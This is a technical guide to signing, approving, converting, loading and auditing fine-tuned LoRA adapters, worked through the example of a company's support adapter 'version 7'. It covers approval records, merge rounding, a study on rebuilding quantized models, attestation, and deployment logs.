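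In-toto can also require several people to perform the same step. Nesbitt gives the example of two independent parties who build the same source and must get matching output. This suits version 7's filtering step, which should give identical results each time, but not the training step, where two runs may differ even when both are done honestly.

TUF is more helpful on who chooses the approvers. A new root file, which lists the trusted keys, needs enough signatures from the old root keys as well as the new ones, so an attacker can't simply publish a list containing his own key. The company can manage its list of approvers the same way. It should keep every past version of the list so an auditor can tell who had authority on the day of the approval.

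For version 7, the company should require one approval from support and one from security, with a deputy for each. An in-toto layout can enforce this with two steps that either the approver or the deputy can sign. A TUF threshold can't, because it only counts signatures from one group of keys.

### How approvals fail

**Approving an unseen digest.** An approver who sees only a digest such as `c41e…09b7` can't know what she is approving. in-toto's *2023 security audit report* (2023) rates a related weakness as its most severe finding: people who carry out individual steps can't verify the intermediate data they receive, so tampering can go unnoticed until the final check.

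SLSA requires that code reviewers be shown clearly what accepting a change would do. A change to weights can't be shown in a readable form, so the approver should see the test results, the changes to the text files, and the answers that versions 6 and 7 gave to the same questions. The evaluation job must compute the adapter's root digest itself and include that digest in its signed report. Otherwise, somebody could attach version 6's good results to version 7.

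The contractor who trained version 7 shouldn't also approve it. An auditor can check this by comparing the names in the training and approval records, but a training record signed by the training service may identify only the service. The service should therefore include in the record the account that started the job.

One person can also pose as two. TUF counts each key only once, which doesn't help if the contractor has two keys. With keyless signing, every signature uses a new key, so the number of keys doesn't show how many people signed. The software has to count distinct people, using a list that links each accepted identity to one person.

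If five people can log in as `releases`, an approval from that account could have come from any of them. The in-toto format won't show that the account is shared, because it identifies whoever performs a step only by a public key. An earlier version of SLSA defined strong authentication as a login that can be traced to a specific person and is hard to steal, such as one that uses a hardware security key. Approvers should have to log in this way.

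**Automated approval.** A script could approve every adapter that scores above 95% on a test. Its signature would be useful evidence that the adapter passed, but it wouldn't show that a responsible person had approved it. SLSA allows exceptions for trusted robots if no single person can influence their code. TUF is stricter and forbids automated online keys for any role that users ultimately rely on for the files they install. The company should follow TUF and have the script sign the test result for the human approvers to read.

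People can also approve without reading what they sign. If the timestamps show that an approver signed eight seconds after receiving a 40-page report, the auditor has good reason to doubt that she read it.

### The complete manifest for version 7

The company keeps all these records in a separate folder from the adapter. The release job then signs a manifest of the records folder so that nobody can later remove a report without detection. The table lists the fields in those records and how far an auditor can check each one. All times are in UTC.

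"Recomputation" means the auditor can repeat a calculation on archived files. "Third party" means someone outside the company can confirm the value. "Only asserted" means the auditor has only the signer's word. The entries apply when everyone signed through the public Sigstore service. If the company used its own certificate authority and log, the identities and times would be only asserted.

| Record | Field | Value | How an auditor can check it |
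|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter signature | Root digest | `c41e…09b7` | Recomputation |
| | Weight file digest | `a97c…3b46` | Recomputation |
| | Version number | 7 | Only asserted |
| | Signer | Release job | Third party |
| | Time of signing | 3 June 2026, 10:12 | Third party |
| Base model | Root digest | `7be2…41c0` | Recomputation |
| | Publisher's identity | In `base-8b.sig` | Third party |
| | Precision in training | bfloat16, not quantized | Only asserted |
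| Dataset commitment | Merkle root | `64f0…a2d8` | Recomputation |
| | Number of records | 1,048,576 | Recomputation |
| | Conversations filtered out | 251,424 | Recomputation, while the raw export exists |
| | Time of commitment | 1 June 2026, 16:30 | Third party |
| | Customers' consent | Given for every conversation | Only asserted |
| Training record | Signer | Training service | Third party |
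| | Code commit | `d17b…0c4e` | Recomputation |
| | Settings file digest | `88a3…f612` | Recomputation |
| | Container image digest | `3ce9…71bd` | Recomputation |
| | Random seeds | 1187 and 2203 | Only asserted |
| | Start and end | 2 June 2026, 09:04 and 13:37 | Only asserted |
| | Person who started the job | The contractor | Only asserted |
| | Inputs used | Those declared, and no others | Only asserted |
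| Evaluation report | Report digest | `2f6c…d95a` | Recomputation |
| | Correct answers | 1,924 of 2,000 | Recomputation, by repeating the test |
| Approval statement | Approvers' accounts | Head of support, security lead | Third party |
| | Approvers' authority | Approver list, version 4 | Only asserted |
| | Times of approval | 8 June 2026, 11:05 and 14:20 | Third party |
| | Permitted use | Customer support chat, English | Only asserted |
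| | Expiry | 8 December 2026 | Only asserted |
| | Approvers read the report | Yes | Only asserted |

Recomputing the code, settings and container digests confirms which files the record refers to, but not that the job ran them. The evidence for that is the "inputs used" entry. The permitted use and expiry are decisions, so the approvers' statement is sufficient evidence for them. The training times are only asserted, but they must fall between the dataset commitment on 1 June and the adapter signature on 3 June, whose times an outside log recorded.

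## Merged and quantized copies of a signed adapter

The records for version 7 identify an adapter folder and a base folder, but a server may run neither. The company can merge the adapter into the base, quantize the result to shrink it, and deploy a new file that none of its earlier signatures cover.

### Why the signatures stop matching

Hugging Face suggests merging to remove the delay of computing the adapter's contribution separately. For version 7, merging replaces W with W + 2BA in 64 of the base model's 291 tensors and produces a complete 16 GB model. Quantizing that model to a common 4-bit format reduces it to about 5 GB, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and changes the bytes of nearly all the other tensors too.

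The publisher's signature fails on the merged model because the weight files have changed. The adapter's signature can't be checked because the deployed folder no longer contains an adapter. The approval doesn't carry over either, because its subject is the adapter's root digest.

One partial check still works after a merge. Version 7 doesn't change 227 of the base's tensors, so if the merged model keeps the base's 16-bit format, the digests of those tensors should match the base's. A mismatch would show that the conversion job changed a tensor that version 7 doesn't. The check doesn't cover the 64 merged tensors, and it stops working after quantization.

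### Rounding during a merge

Merging also loses information. Large models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. Neighbouring values are 0.00048828125 apart in the range from 0.0625 to 0.125, and 0.0078125 apart in the range from 1 to 2.

Suppose the base has a weight of 0.10009765625 and the adapter adds 1.0 to it:

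1. The exact sum is 1.10009765625.
2. Bfloat16 has no such value. The nearest ones are 1.09375 and 1.1015625, and the second is closer, so the software stores 1.1015625.
3. Subtracting 1.0 gives 0.1015625, which is about 1.5% larger than the original weight.

Fifteen different bfloat16 weights, from 0.09814453125 to 0.10498046875, give 1.1015625 after this merge. Someone who has only the merged weight and the update can't tell which one was the original.

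Real updates are usually much smaller than 1.0, and rounding can erase a very small one. Adding 0.0002 to the same weight leaves it at 0.10009765625, because the update is less than half the gap to the next value. If the server keeps the adapter separate, the same update still contributes to the layer's output. The merged model can therefore behave slightly differently from the base and adapter that the company tested.

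In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user compared a 32-layer model's output before and after merging. The model turns a text into 4,096 numbers, and about 10% of them stayed the same. The root-mean-square difference was 0.046 and the largest was 0.5. Someone replied that some loss of precision is inevitable, that a discrepancy of this size is normal, and that it gets worse with stronger quantization. The figures come from a single example and don't show whether a chat assistant's answers would change. For version 7, the company would have to rerun its 2,000 test questions on the merged model.

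### Keeping the original base and adapter

PEFT's merge code adds the update to the base weight and replaces that weight with the sum (snarayan21, 2024, *Decrease memory usage of merge_and_unload*). PEFT can also "unmerge" an adapter by subtracting the update, but the rounding example shows that this may not restore the original weight. The company should therefore archive the signed base and adapter folders before any conversion and keep them after merging. To undo a merge, it should reload the original files.

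The same rule applies to a server that merges adapters in memory. Suppose it merges version 7 for speed, then subtracts it to make room for version 8. The base files on disk still have the root digest `7be2…41c0`, but version 8 runs on weights that contain rounding errors left by version 7, and further swaps can add more. An auditor who rebuilds version 8 from the archived files gets a slightly different model and can't tell why from the digests. The server can avoid this by reloading the base at every swap.

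### Signing again and re-deriving

The company can sign the merged or quantized folder with OMS like any other model. The new signature proves who converted it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can also validly sign a backdoored file.

Re-derivation tests a conversion by having someone else repeat it from the signed base and the signed adapter, then compare the digest of the result with the deployed file's. A match proves that the conversion was faithful, even if the person who first did it was dishonest. The method requires all the inputs and a conversion that gives the same bytes every time.

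An auditor needs both the signature and the re-derivation. A customer who receives only the quantized file usually can't re-derive it, because the company won't give her the adapter. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders re-derive the file and publish signed results in a transparency log. For a private adapter, the company could give one outside auditor confidential access to the inputs.

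Repeating the conversion on only a random sample of blocks saves little. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks were altered, a verifier would need to check roughly 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would also have to download the full 14 GB source, since an ordinary digest can't authenticate part of a file.

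Re-derivation doesn't show that the inputs are harmless. If the contractor trained a backdoor into version 7, a correct merge reproduces it. Liu and Tsai also discuss Mind the Gap, an attack that prepares a full-precision model to misbehave only after quantization. Tests of the unquantized model could miss it, so the company has to test the file it will deploy.

### The study of 198 quantized repositories

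In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could re-derive the quantized models that people download most. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the model format of llama.cpp. Two had no weight file, leaving 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They read only the header of one file from each.

For each file, the researchers looked for the full-precision weights, the quantizing software's version, any calibration file, and the build environment, including the compiler and the processor type the software was built for. None of the 198 repositories disclosed everything, and the build environment was the only gap common to all of them. GGUF has no field for it, and the model cards, which describe each model in ordinary text, didn't fully describe it either. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release,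 and one gave some of the build flags.

The weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories, but that count includes fine-tuned models for which only the parent's weights are public, and nobody can re-derive a fine-tuned model from its parent alone. The count fell to 111 when the repository itself had to contain a full-precision file.

**The re-derivation trial.** Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of four Qwen models. One publisher had made them all and disclosed more than most. Following the model cards alone, Liu and Tsai reproduced one file of the eight. The cards omitted two settings:

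- The number type of each tensor. The label `Q4_K_M` refers to a standard mixture of types, but for the three newer models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The file's header lists the actual types, so a verifier can copy them from there.
- Whether the compiler combined multiplications and additions, which is called floating-point contraction.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five matched on Arm processors. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensor data because the quantizer can write a local file path into the metadata.

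The file that failed on x86 came from an older llama.cpp release that tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. Two 8-bit files also failed on Arm, each because one tensor had blocks of zeros with different bytes but the same values.

The compiler setting can determine whether a processor calculates a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one combined step with a single rounding. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds from 5.6088 to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The combined step gives 0.0088. The quantizer does such calculations to find the best scale for each block of weights. If two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one it chooses and therefore the bytes it writes.

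Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using the default builds. Three of the four outputs differed between the machines. All four matched after they compiled the software with `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from combining a multiplication and an addition into one step. The x86 build in the trial didn't combine these steps by default, so the setting made no difference there. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Other developers had already found the cause and proposed this setting as llama.cpp's default, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

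Some quantizers use a calibration file called an importance matrix, or imatrix, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute a published imatrix from the same model and text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the median difference was only 0.0055%. Quantizing with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. An auditor therefore needs the original calibration file, since the sample text isn't enough to recreate it exactly.

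A near match does not give a verifier good evidence that nobody tampered with a file. Liu and Tsai compared harmless build differences with deliberate tampering in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A statistical test that tolerated all the harmless differences they had measured could miss about two million small, evenly spread edits. In a separate experiment, they edited only the numbers for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected this edit.

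The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclosed, and Liu and Tsai didn't show that the files can't be reproduced. They estimate that a verifier willing to guess the build environment could re-derive at least three of them. Their trial covered only Qwen models and one IBM Granite model, which matched completely once they had its tensor types, and all the quantization ran in llama.cpp on ordinary processors. They studied complete models rather than adapters and didn't test merging.

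### What a conversion record must contain

Merging adds its own sources of variation. In July 2024, *Cast to fp32 if using bf16 weights on cpu during merge_and_unload* (snarayan21, 2024) changed PEFT to merge bfloat16 weights on a CPU in 32 bits and then convert the result back. The change was meant to save time, since merging a small model on a Mac had taken 8.8 seconds in bfloat16 but 0.14 seconds in 32 bits. It can also affect rounding, so the same merge script may produce different bytes with an older version of PEFT or on a GPU.

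For a merged and quantized copy of version 7, the record should contain:

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Root digests of the base and the adapter | To start from the signed inputs |
| Scale, and the merge order if there are several adapters | The same files give different weights at another scale, and the order can affect rounding |
| Merge library and version, processor type, and precision of the calculation | Each can change the rounding |
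| Digest of the merged model before quantization | To see whether a mismatch began in the merge or later |
| Version of the GGUF converter | A newer version can write different metadata |
| Quantizer release, compiler, processor type and build flags | The default builds gave different bytes on different machines |
| Number type of every tensor | The format's label doesn't determine them all |
| Digest of the calibration file, if there is one, and an archived copy | Recomputing it may give different values |
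| Digests of the tokenizer and chat template | The GGUF file includes both |
| Name, size and digests of the output | To identify the deployed file and compare it with the re-derived one |

The person or job that did the conversion should sign the record and include a timestamp from an outside service. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models on ordinary processors, recommends a similar but shorter list for benchmarks, because "same model" isn't precise enough once several conversions exist.

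The record also has to identify the base weights used in the merge, which may differ from those used in training. An adapter trained on a 4-bit base could be merged into the original 16-bit weights or into a 16-bit copy of the 4-bit weights. A reply in the forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora* recommends converting the quantized base back to 16 bits before merging. The code in the thread also saves the merged model with safetensors turned off, which brings back the risks of pickle.

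SLSA provenance can record all these fields, but Liu and Tsai found no signing or provenance specification that requires the calibration file as an input or describes the build environment well enough to recreate it. Sharif's draft includes a hash of the quantization tool, which identifies the program, but an auditor with a different kind of processor can't use the hash to build an equivalent one.

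Before relying on its procedure, the company should test it by having two people convert version 7 on separate machines and compare digests. If the company only needs version 7 to run in llama.cpp, it can avoid merging, because llama.cpp can load an adapter from its own small GGUF file alongside the base model. That file also needs a new signature, but an auditor can repeat the conversion in seconds.

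### Inferring lineage when no record survives

If an auditor finds an unlabelled 16 GB model on one of the company's servers, with no conversion record, the auditor may still be able to identify its base model from the weights. Cisco's free *Model Provenance Kit* compares a model with another model or with a database of about 150 base models (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, April 2026).

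The program first compares the models' configurations. It can also calculate an identity score from five features of the weights. Two features describe the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text), and a third uses the small normalization layers. The fourth compares the overall size of the weights in each layer, and the fifth compares the weights themselves. According to Cisco, fine-tuning largely preserves such features, while independently trained models have almost no correlation between their weights.

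Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, including some with merged LoRA adapters. It classified 96.4% of them correctly and recognised 94.6% of the 55 related pairs. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. But the published percentages imply that three errors were missed relationships and one was a false match between unrelated models, which drastic changes don't seem to explain. Cisco also set the weighting of the five features on a 111-pair benchmark. If it used the same pairs for the test, the program may do worse on new models.

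The verdict can also be misleading, because the program reports a "Confirmed Match" if two configurations match closely enough, whatever the weights contain. Cisco warns that a configuration can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The auditor should therefore read the identity score separately.

Even that score can't reliably distinguish version 7 from version 6. Both adapters change only the query and value projections, so the embeddings and normalization layers remain identical to those in the base model. Three of the five features would therefore match perfectly for either version, and for a copy with a backdoor in the same projections.

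Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, used the identity score to study 22 NVIDIA models with documented Qwen ancestry. On average, about three of each model's 15 closest matches were Qwen models (20.9%). Chance would give just under two, because Qwen models made up 12.0% of the whole catalogue. The pattern is clear for the group but is weak evidence about any single model, so Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate. They require official documentation, a check of the original weights or an authoritative outside analysis before they accept a specific parent. Similarity also doesn't show which of two models came first, and it can fade as people modify a model further.

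A matching digest identifies one exact sequence of bytes, while a similarity score shows only that two models are probably related. If the company still has its archive, the auditor can use the score to find the likely base, merge each archived adapter into it and compare digests. An exact match shows which adapter was used. If nothing matches, she can subtract the base from the unknown model and see which adapter's update is closest to the difference. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish some facts about the size or rank of the change without revealing the weights. A close fit to version 7 would be strong evidence of the model's origin, but rounding errors could still mask a few deliberate edits.

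## Checking adapters at load time and reconstructing past updates

If every server checks version 7 of the adapter as it loads the files and saves the result, an auditor can look up what each server loaded. She has to identify a model from its weights only if nobody kept that record. The company can also check the adapter earlier, but the files can change between those checks and loading.

### From upload to memory

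Google recommends verifying a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when someone selects it for an application, and when another training run uses it. A company with its own servers can also verify the signature when its cluster admits a new server process and when that process loads the adapter.

| Check | What it can stop | What can go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the model store | A file that changed on its way from the release job | Someone with access to the store replaces the folder |
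| Promotion to production | An adapter without test results or approval | The deployment refers to a tag, and someone moves the tag |
| Admission to the cluster | A server whose adapter has the wrong signature or digest | Someone changes the files on a shared disk |
| Loading into memory | Any file that differs from the approved one | An operator swaps in another adapter while the server runs |

The company can't skip the load-time check, because it catches changes made in any of the earlier gaps between checks. The earlier checks are useful because their failures are less disruptive. An engineer can sort out a mismatch at upload in a few minutes, while a mismatch at loading can leave customers without an assistant.

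### Admission to a cluster

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes inserts a container into each new pod that has a particular label. This container runs first and verifies the model with `model_signing`. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

Sigstore describes the add-on as alpha software. A pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The version Sigstore describes supports only one validation rule per namespace (a division of the cluster), and the rule specifies one folder and one signer. Version 7 and its base model have different signers, so the company would have to check one of them another way. Sigstore's example also mounts the model's disk without making it read-only, so a program with access to the disk could change the model after the check.

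Packaging the model as a container image avoids the last problem, since Kubernetes can fetch the image by digest and mounts it read-only. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working policy that admits a model image only if it comes from an internal registry by digest, has the operator's signature, and has a signed bill of materials with a permitted licence. Mikhalev tests the policy with seven pods, one that should be admitted and six that should be refused. The cluster refused one test model with a valid signature because its bill of materials listed its licence as GPL version 3. The company could use the same mechanism to require an approval statement for version 7.

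An admission policy runs only when a pod starts. It can't check an adapter that the server downloads an hour later.

### The gap between checking a file and reading it

Suppose a start-up script finishes verifying the adapter folder five seconds before the serving software opens it. An attacker who can write to the folder could replace the weight file during that gap, then restore the original once the server has loaded the substitute. The log would show a successful verification, and verifying the folder again later would also succeed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

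The loader can prevent it by reading the file once and using the same bytes for both purposes:

```
data = open("adapter_model.safetensors", "rb").read()
if sha256(data).hexdigest() != approved_digest:
    raise SystemExit("digest mismatch")
tensors = safetensors.torch.load(data)
```

After the first line, changes to the file on disk no longer matter. Keeping the file open between the check and the load isn't enough, because an attacker can overwrite its contents in place. The safetensors library normally maps a file into memory and may read parts of it from disk only when it needs them.

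Most serving programs accept a folder's path and read the files themselves. With these programs, the server should copy version 7 into a directory that only the loader's account can write to, then verify and load that copy. If the server verifies the original and then copies it, the files could still change between the check and the copy.

An attacker with administrator rights can defeat both methods by changing the checking program. Hashing on the GPU narrows the gap further, but Gan and Ghodsi assume the verifying machine is secure and consider only tampering before the model reaches GPU memory. Serving software can also rescale or rearrange an adapter's numbers while loading them, so a digest computed from GPU memory may differ from the file's even without tampering.

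### Loading adapters while the server runs

vLLM, a widely used serving program, lets an operator name an adapter in the start command, send a load request to the running server, or install a plugin that fetches adapters on demand. In its documentation, vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, there is no signature or digest check for any of these methods. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide for its Dynamo serving system, doesn't describe one either. Dynamo can fetch adapters at runtime from a local folder, S3 storage or Hugging Face. The guide lists "validation" among the tasks of the code that downloads them, without explaining what that code validates. Either program could contain an undocumented check, but a company can't rely on one, so it has to verify the adapter itself.

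vLLM turns runtime loading off by default and warns against using it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Red Hat (2026) reports that the setting nevertheless reaches production when someone copies a test configuration. Anyone who can reach the server's port can then load an adapter, use it and remove it, leaving no audit entry beyond an ordinary HTTP success code. Red Hat says the setting must never appear in a production configuration. But AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists it as a requirement for managing vLLM adapters with AIBrix, so AIBrix users can't follow that advice. SGLang, another serving program, also has calls for loading and unloading adapters at runtime.

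With an on-demand plugin, even a user's request can trigger a load. If the request names a model that vLLM doesn't recognise, the plugin looks for an adapter with that name. The company could write a plugin that verifies each adapter after downloading it. The verified copy has to be in a protected directory so that nobody can change it before vLLM reads the files from the path the plugin provides.

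Red Hat recommends loading approved adapters through the start command. A comment in its example calls the path `/mnt/adapters/approved-v1.2.3` "digest-pinned", but the path contains only a version number, and the command doesn't check a digest. The start option `--lora-target-modules` limits which matrices the adapter may change. Setting it to `o_proj` should disable version 7 completely, because version 7 changes only the query and value projections. The load record therefore needs to include the start command.

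vLLM can also replace an adapter's weights under the same name, and its list of loaded models shows each adapter's name and location but not its digest. Reusing a name may affect answers too. To save work, Dynamo reuses intermediate results for text it has already processed, and it uses the adapter's name to keep different adapters' results apart. If version 8 replaces version 7 under the same name and the software doesn't clear the old results, some of version 8's answers could partly depend on version 7. A name such as `support-v7-c41e` avoids this and makes the logs easier to read.

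### An acceptance policy for version 7

The company can put its rules for loading a support adapter on one page. A server may load the adapter only if all of these conditions hold:

1. `model_signing` verifies the protected copy of the folder under the release job's identity. The server doesn't ignore unsigned files or allow exclusions beyond the program's defaults.
2. The adapter's root digest is on the current deployment list, which two approvers sign and which specifies the adapter for each server.
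3. The base folder passes its own signature check, and its root digest and precision match the adapter's settings file.
4. Support and security have both approved this adapter, with this base, for customer support chat, and the approval hasn't expired.
5. The folder contains no Python or pickle files.
6. Runtime loading is off.
7. A separate system has confirmed that it stored the server's load record.

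If any condition fails, the server takes no customer requests and alerts an engineer. It shouldn't fall back to the base model alone, which wasn't trained on the company's refund policy. The deployment list can change and the approval can expire while the adapter is running, so the server repeats those two checks every hour.

If the base model's publisher doesn't sign its files, the company can check them against the manifest it signed when it downloaded them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, and warn that no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a file is. The company should therefore not accept good test results in place of a missing adapter signature.

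### What hardware attestation covers

An intruder who controls a server could skip the policy and still write a normal load record. Hardware attestation makes this harder because the processor signs the evidence with a key that the server's administrator normally can't read.

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents into a value called a measurement. A verifier then sends a random number, called a nonce, and the processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. The nonce shows that the report is new, and certificates link the signing key to the chip's manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel. A GPU that supports this process produces its own signed report.

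NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for fresh evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine's image, its launch configuration and the firmware, but not about the adapter. If the company builds version 7 into the image, a different adapter changes the measurement. But if the server downloads its adapter after starting, the measurement is the same whether it downloads version 7, version 6 or a file with a backdoor.

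Some hardware can also record later events. Intel's TDX technology and the security chip called a TPM have registers that running software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the event)

If the loader extends a register with version 7's digest and later with version 8's, the final value depends on both digests and their order. The loader can't undo the version 7 entry without restarting the machine. However, the register records only what the software reports to it, so the verifier has to know that the measured image can't use any adapter, including one loaded at runtime, without reporting it first.

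MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that most attestation still checks trust only at start-up, although an attacker can compromise the workload later. Version 0.9.6 of MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework*, a public review draft from 2026, includes a section on the integrity of model weights.

Protected virtual machines also aren't designed to resist physical attacks, and an attestation report doesn't show who hosts the machine, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). An insider could run the approved image on hardware at home, where he would have time to tamper with the chip. The auditor should ask for evidence that includes the chip's unique identifier and check that identifier against the company's equipment list. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, evidence without such an identifier allows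 diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one machine ends up at another.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses attestation to decide which servers may decrypt a model. It is meant for a model builder whose customer runs the model on the customer's own machines. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the procedure:

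1. The builder encrypts the weights. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software.
2. A server asks the key service for a single-use challenge. It returns attestation evidence that includes the challenge and a temporary public key.
3. The key service compares the evidence with the manifest. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only that server can read it.
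4. The server has to renew its authorisation regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key.

In Siddique's demonstration, the key service releases the key to one server with an approved measurement and refuses another whose measurement has changed. The demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the program's logic and not the hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the public test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Siddique calls the test suite a self-test and acknowledges that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove that a real server erased its key.

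More basically, all hardware attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. If an attacker extracts the key, the attacker's reports verify exactly like genuine ones. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

For version 7, WCM helps only if the company also encrypts the adapter and gives it a manifest. The key service's records would then show when each approved server received the means to decrypt version 7, though not whether the server used it to answer customers. If the company protects only the base model and the approved software accepts unencrypted adapters at runtime, someone can swap the adapter without changing the measurement or needing another key. Siddique makes a similar point about data theft, which is that attestation doesn't remove a function for exporting weights if the approved software has one.

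### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Suppose a customer disputes an answer from 14:05 UTC on 20 August 2026, and an auditor wants to know which adapter produced it. The transparency log is an obvious place to start.

Sigstore's log has an entry for version 7 from 3 June. The log's operator can prove that the entry is in the log with a Merkle proof, as the company does for its training conversations, and the auditor checks the proof against the log's signed root. For a log with about a billion entries (2³⁰), the proof has 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

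An inclusion proof covers only one state of the log. The operator could build a new tree that omits an embarrassing entry and still prove that all the others are included. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a newer log contains every entry in an older one, in the same order.

Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, numbered 0 to 5, and the log now has eight. The operator sends her three digests, which cover entries 0–3, 4–5 and 6–7.

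1. She combines the digests for 0–3 and 4–5. The result has to match the root she saved.
2. She combines the digests for 4–5 and 6–7 to get the digest for 4–7, and then combines the digest for 0–3 with that. The result has to match the current root.

The same digests for entries 0 to 5 lead to both roots, so the operator hasn't changed, removed or reordered those entries. A proof between two large logs needs only a few dozen digests.

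The check requires an old root from a source the operator doesn't control. The operator could also show the auditor one log and everyone else another, and keep each log consistent over time. To detect this, people have to compare the roots they receive, or independent witnesses have to sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. The company should save a signed root with every adapter release and give a copy to its outside auditor.

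### Why a signing log can't show what ran

As Red Hat explains, Sigstore's log records signing events. Version 7's entry proves that the release job signed it on 3 June, but a company can sign an adapter and never deploy it. It can also redeploy an old adapter without signing anything new, and a badly configured server can load an unsigned one. The company therefore needs a second log for deployments, with an entry each time a server loads or unloads an adapter:

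```
{
  "server": "support-12",
  "sequence": 131,
  "previous_record": "e2b7…40fa",
  "event": "load",
  "time": "2026-08-20T13:52:07Z",
  "adapter_root": "19af…77d2",
  "base_root": "7be2…41c0",
  "name": "support-v6-19af",
  "deployment_list": 57,
  "start_command_sha256": "8c05…e913",
  "latest_log_root": "f6d1…228b"
}
```

In the example, the company has 40 servers. On 20 August, some customers complained about slow answers, and the approvers signed deployment list 57, which returned four servers to version 6 for comparison. List 58 restored version 7 on all of them.

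The request log shows that server 12 produced the disputed answer at 14:05. According to the deployment log, server 12 loaded version 6 at 13:52 and version 7 at 14:31, so the answer came from version 6. The signing log has no entry for that day, because the company had signed that version months earlier. An auditor who looked only for the newest signed adapter would have picked version 7.

Server 12's clock could have been wrong, so the record also contains the latest root from an outside log. The server can't have written the record before that root existed. If the server sends the record's digest to the outside log immediately, the log's timestamp gives the latest time the server could have written the record.

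Companies may eventually be able to use a common format for such records. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a proposed format for hardware-backed evidence of which software ran and under which policies. Sharif's draft goes further by proposing that the server sign each answer along with information about the model's origin. This would remove the need to match the request log with the deployment log, but a compromised server could still load version 6 and sign its answers as version 7's.

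### Missing records

Each record contains a sequence number and the digest of the record before it. If someone deletes record 131, there is a gap between 130 and 132, and record 132 contains a digest that matches no remaining record. Someone could still delete the most recent records without leaving a gap. To help detect this, each server should report its latest sequence number and digest every hour to a system outside its administrators' control.

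A server that never reports leaves no gap in the deployment log. The auditor can find it by comparing the log with a list that somebody else keeps, such as the load balancer's list of servers that received customer requests. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider's invoices are better evidence because the company's staff can't edit the provider's copy.

A consistency proof can reveal that someone deleted a record from a log, but it can't restore the contents, so the company should keep a second copy of the log under a different administrator. There is no need to delete old records to save storage, since 40 servers that each write a 500-byte report every hour produce only about 175 MB a year.

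### Replay, rollback and revoked keys

The deployment list stops an attacker from swapping the validly signed version 6 back in, but only if the attacker can't also replay an old list.

The company can copy a defence from TUF. Nesbitt explains that TUF's signed snapshots have version numbers that only go up, and clients reject any snapshot with a lower number than the last one they accepted. A separate key signs short-lived statements that the snapshot is still current. For version 7, each server should remember the highest list number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. An automated service can sign an hourly statement such as "list 58 is current", valid for 24 hours. If an attacker blocks new lists, the last statement expires and the server stops accepting the old list.

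Someone who steals the automated key can keep an old list valid but can't add an adapter to it. Each list should therefore also have its own expiry date, perhaps after 30 days. The drawback of short validity periods is that servers stop taking requests if the signing service is down for longer than a day.

Restoring a server's disk from a backup can also return the highest list number stored there to an older value. Attestation doesn't prevent this. In *Attestation Is not Enough*, the blockchain project Oasis points out that a report can prove that the right code is running but not that the code has loaded current data, and recommends anchoring the state on a blockchain. For this company, it is enough for the server to send a nonce to the deployment service at start-up and get back a signed reply with the nonce and the current list number.

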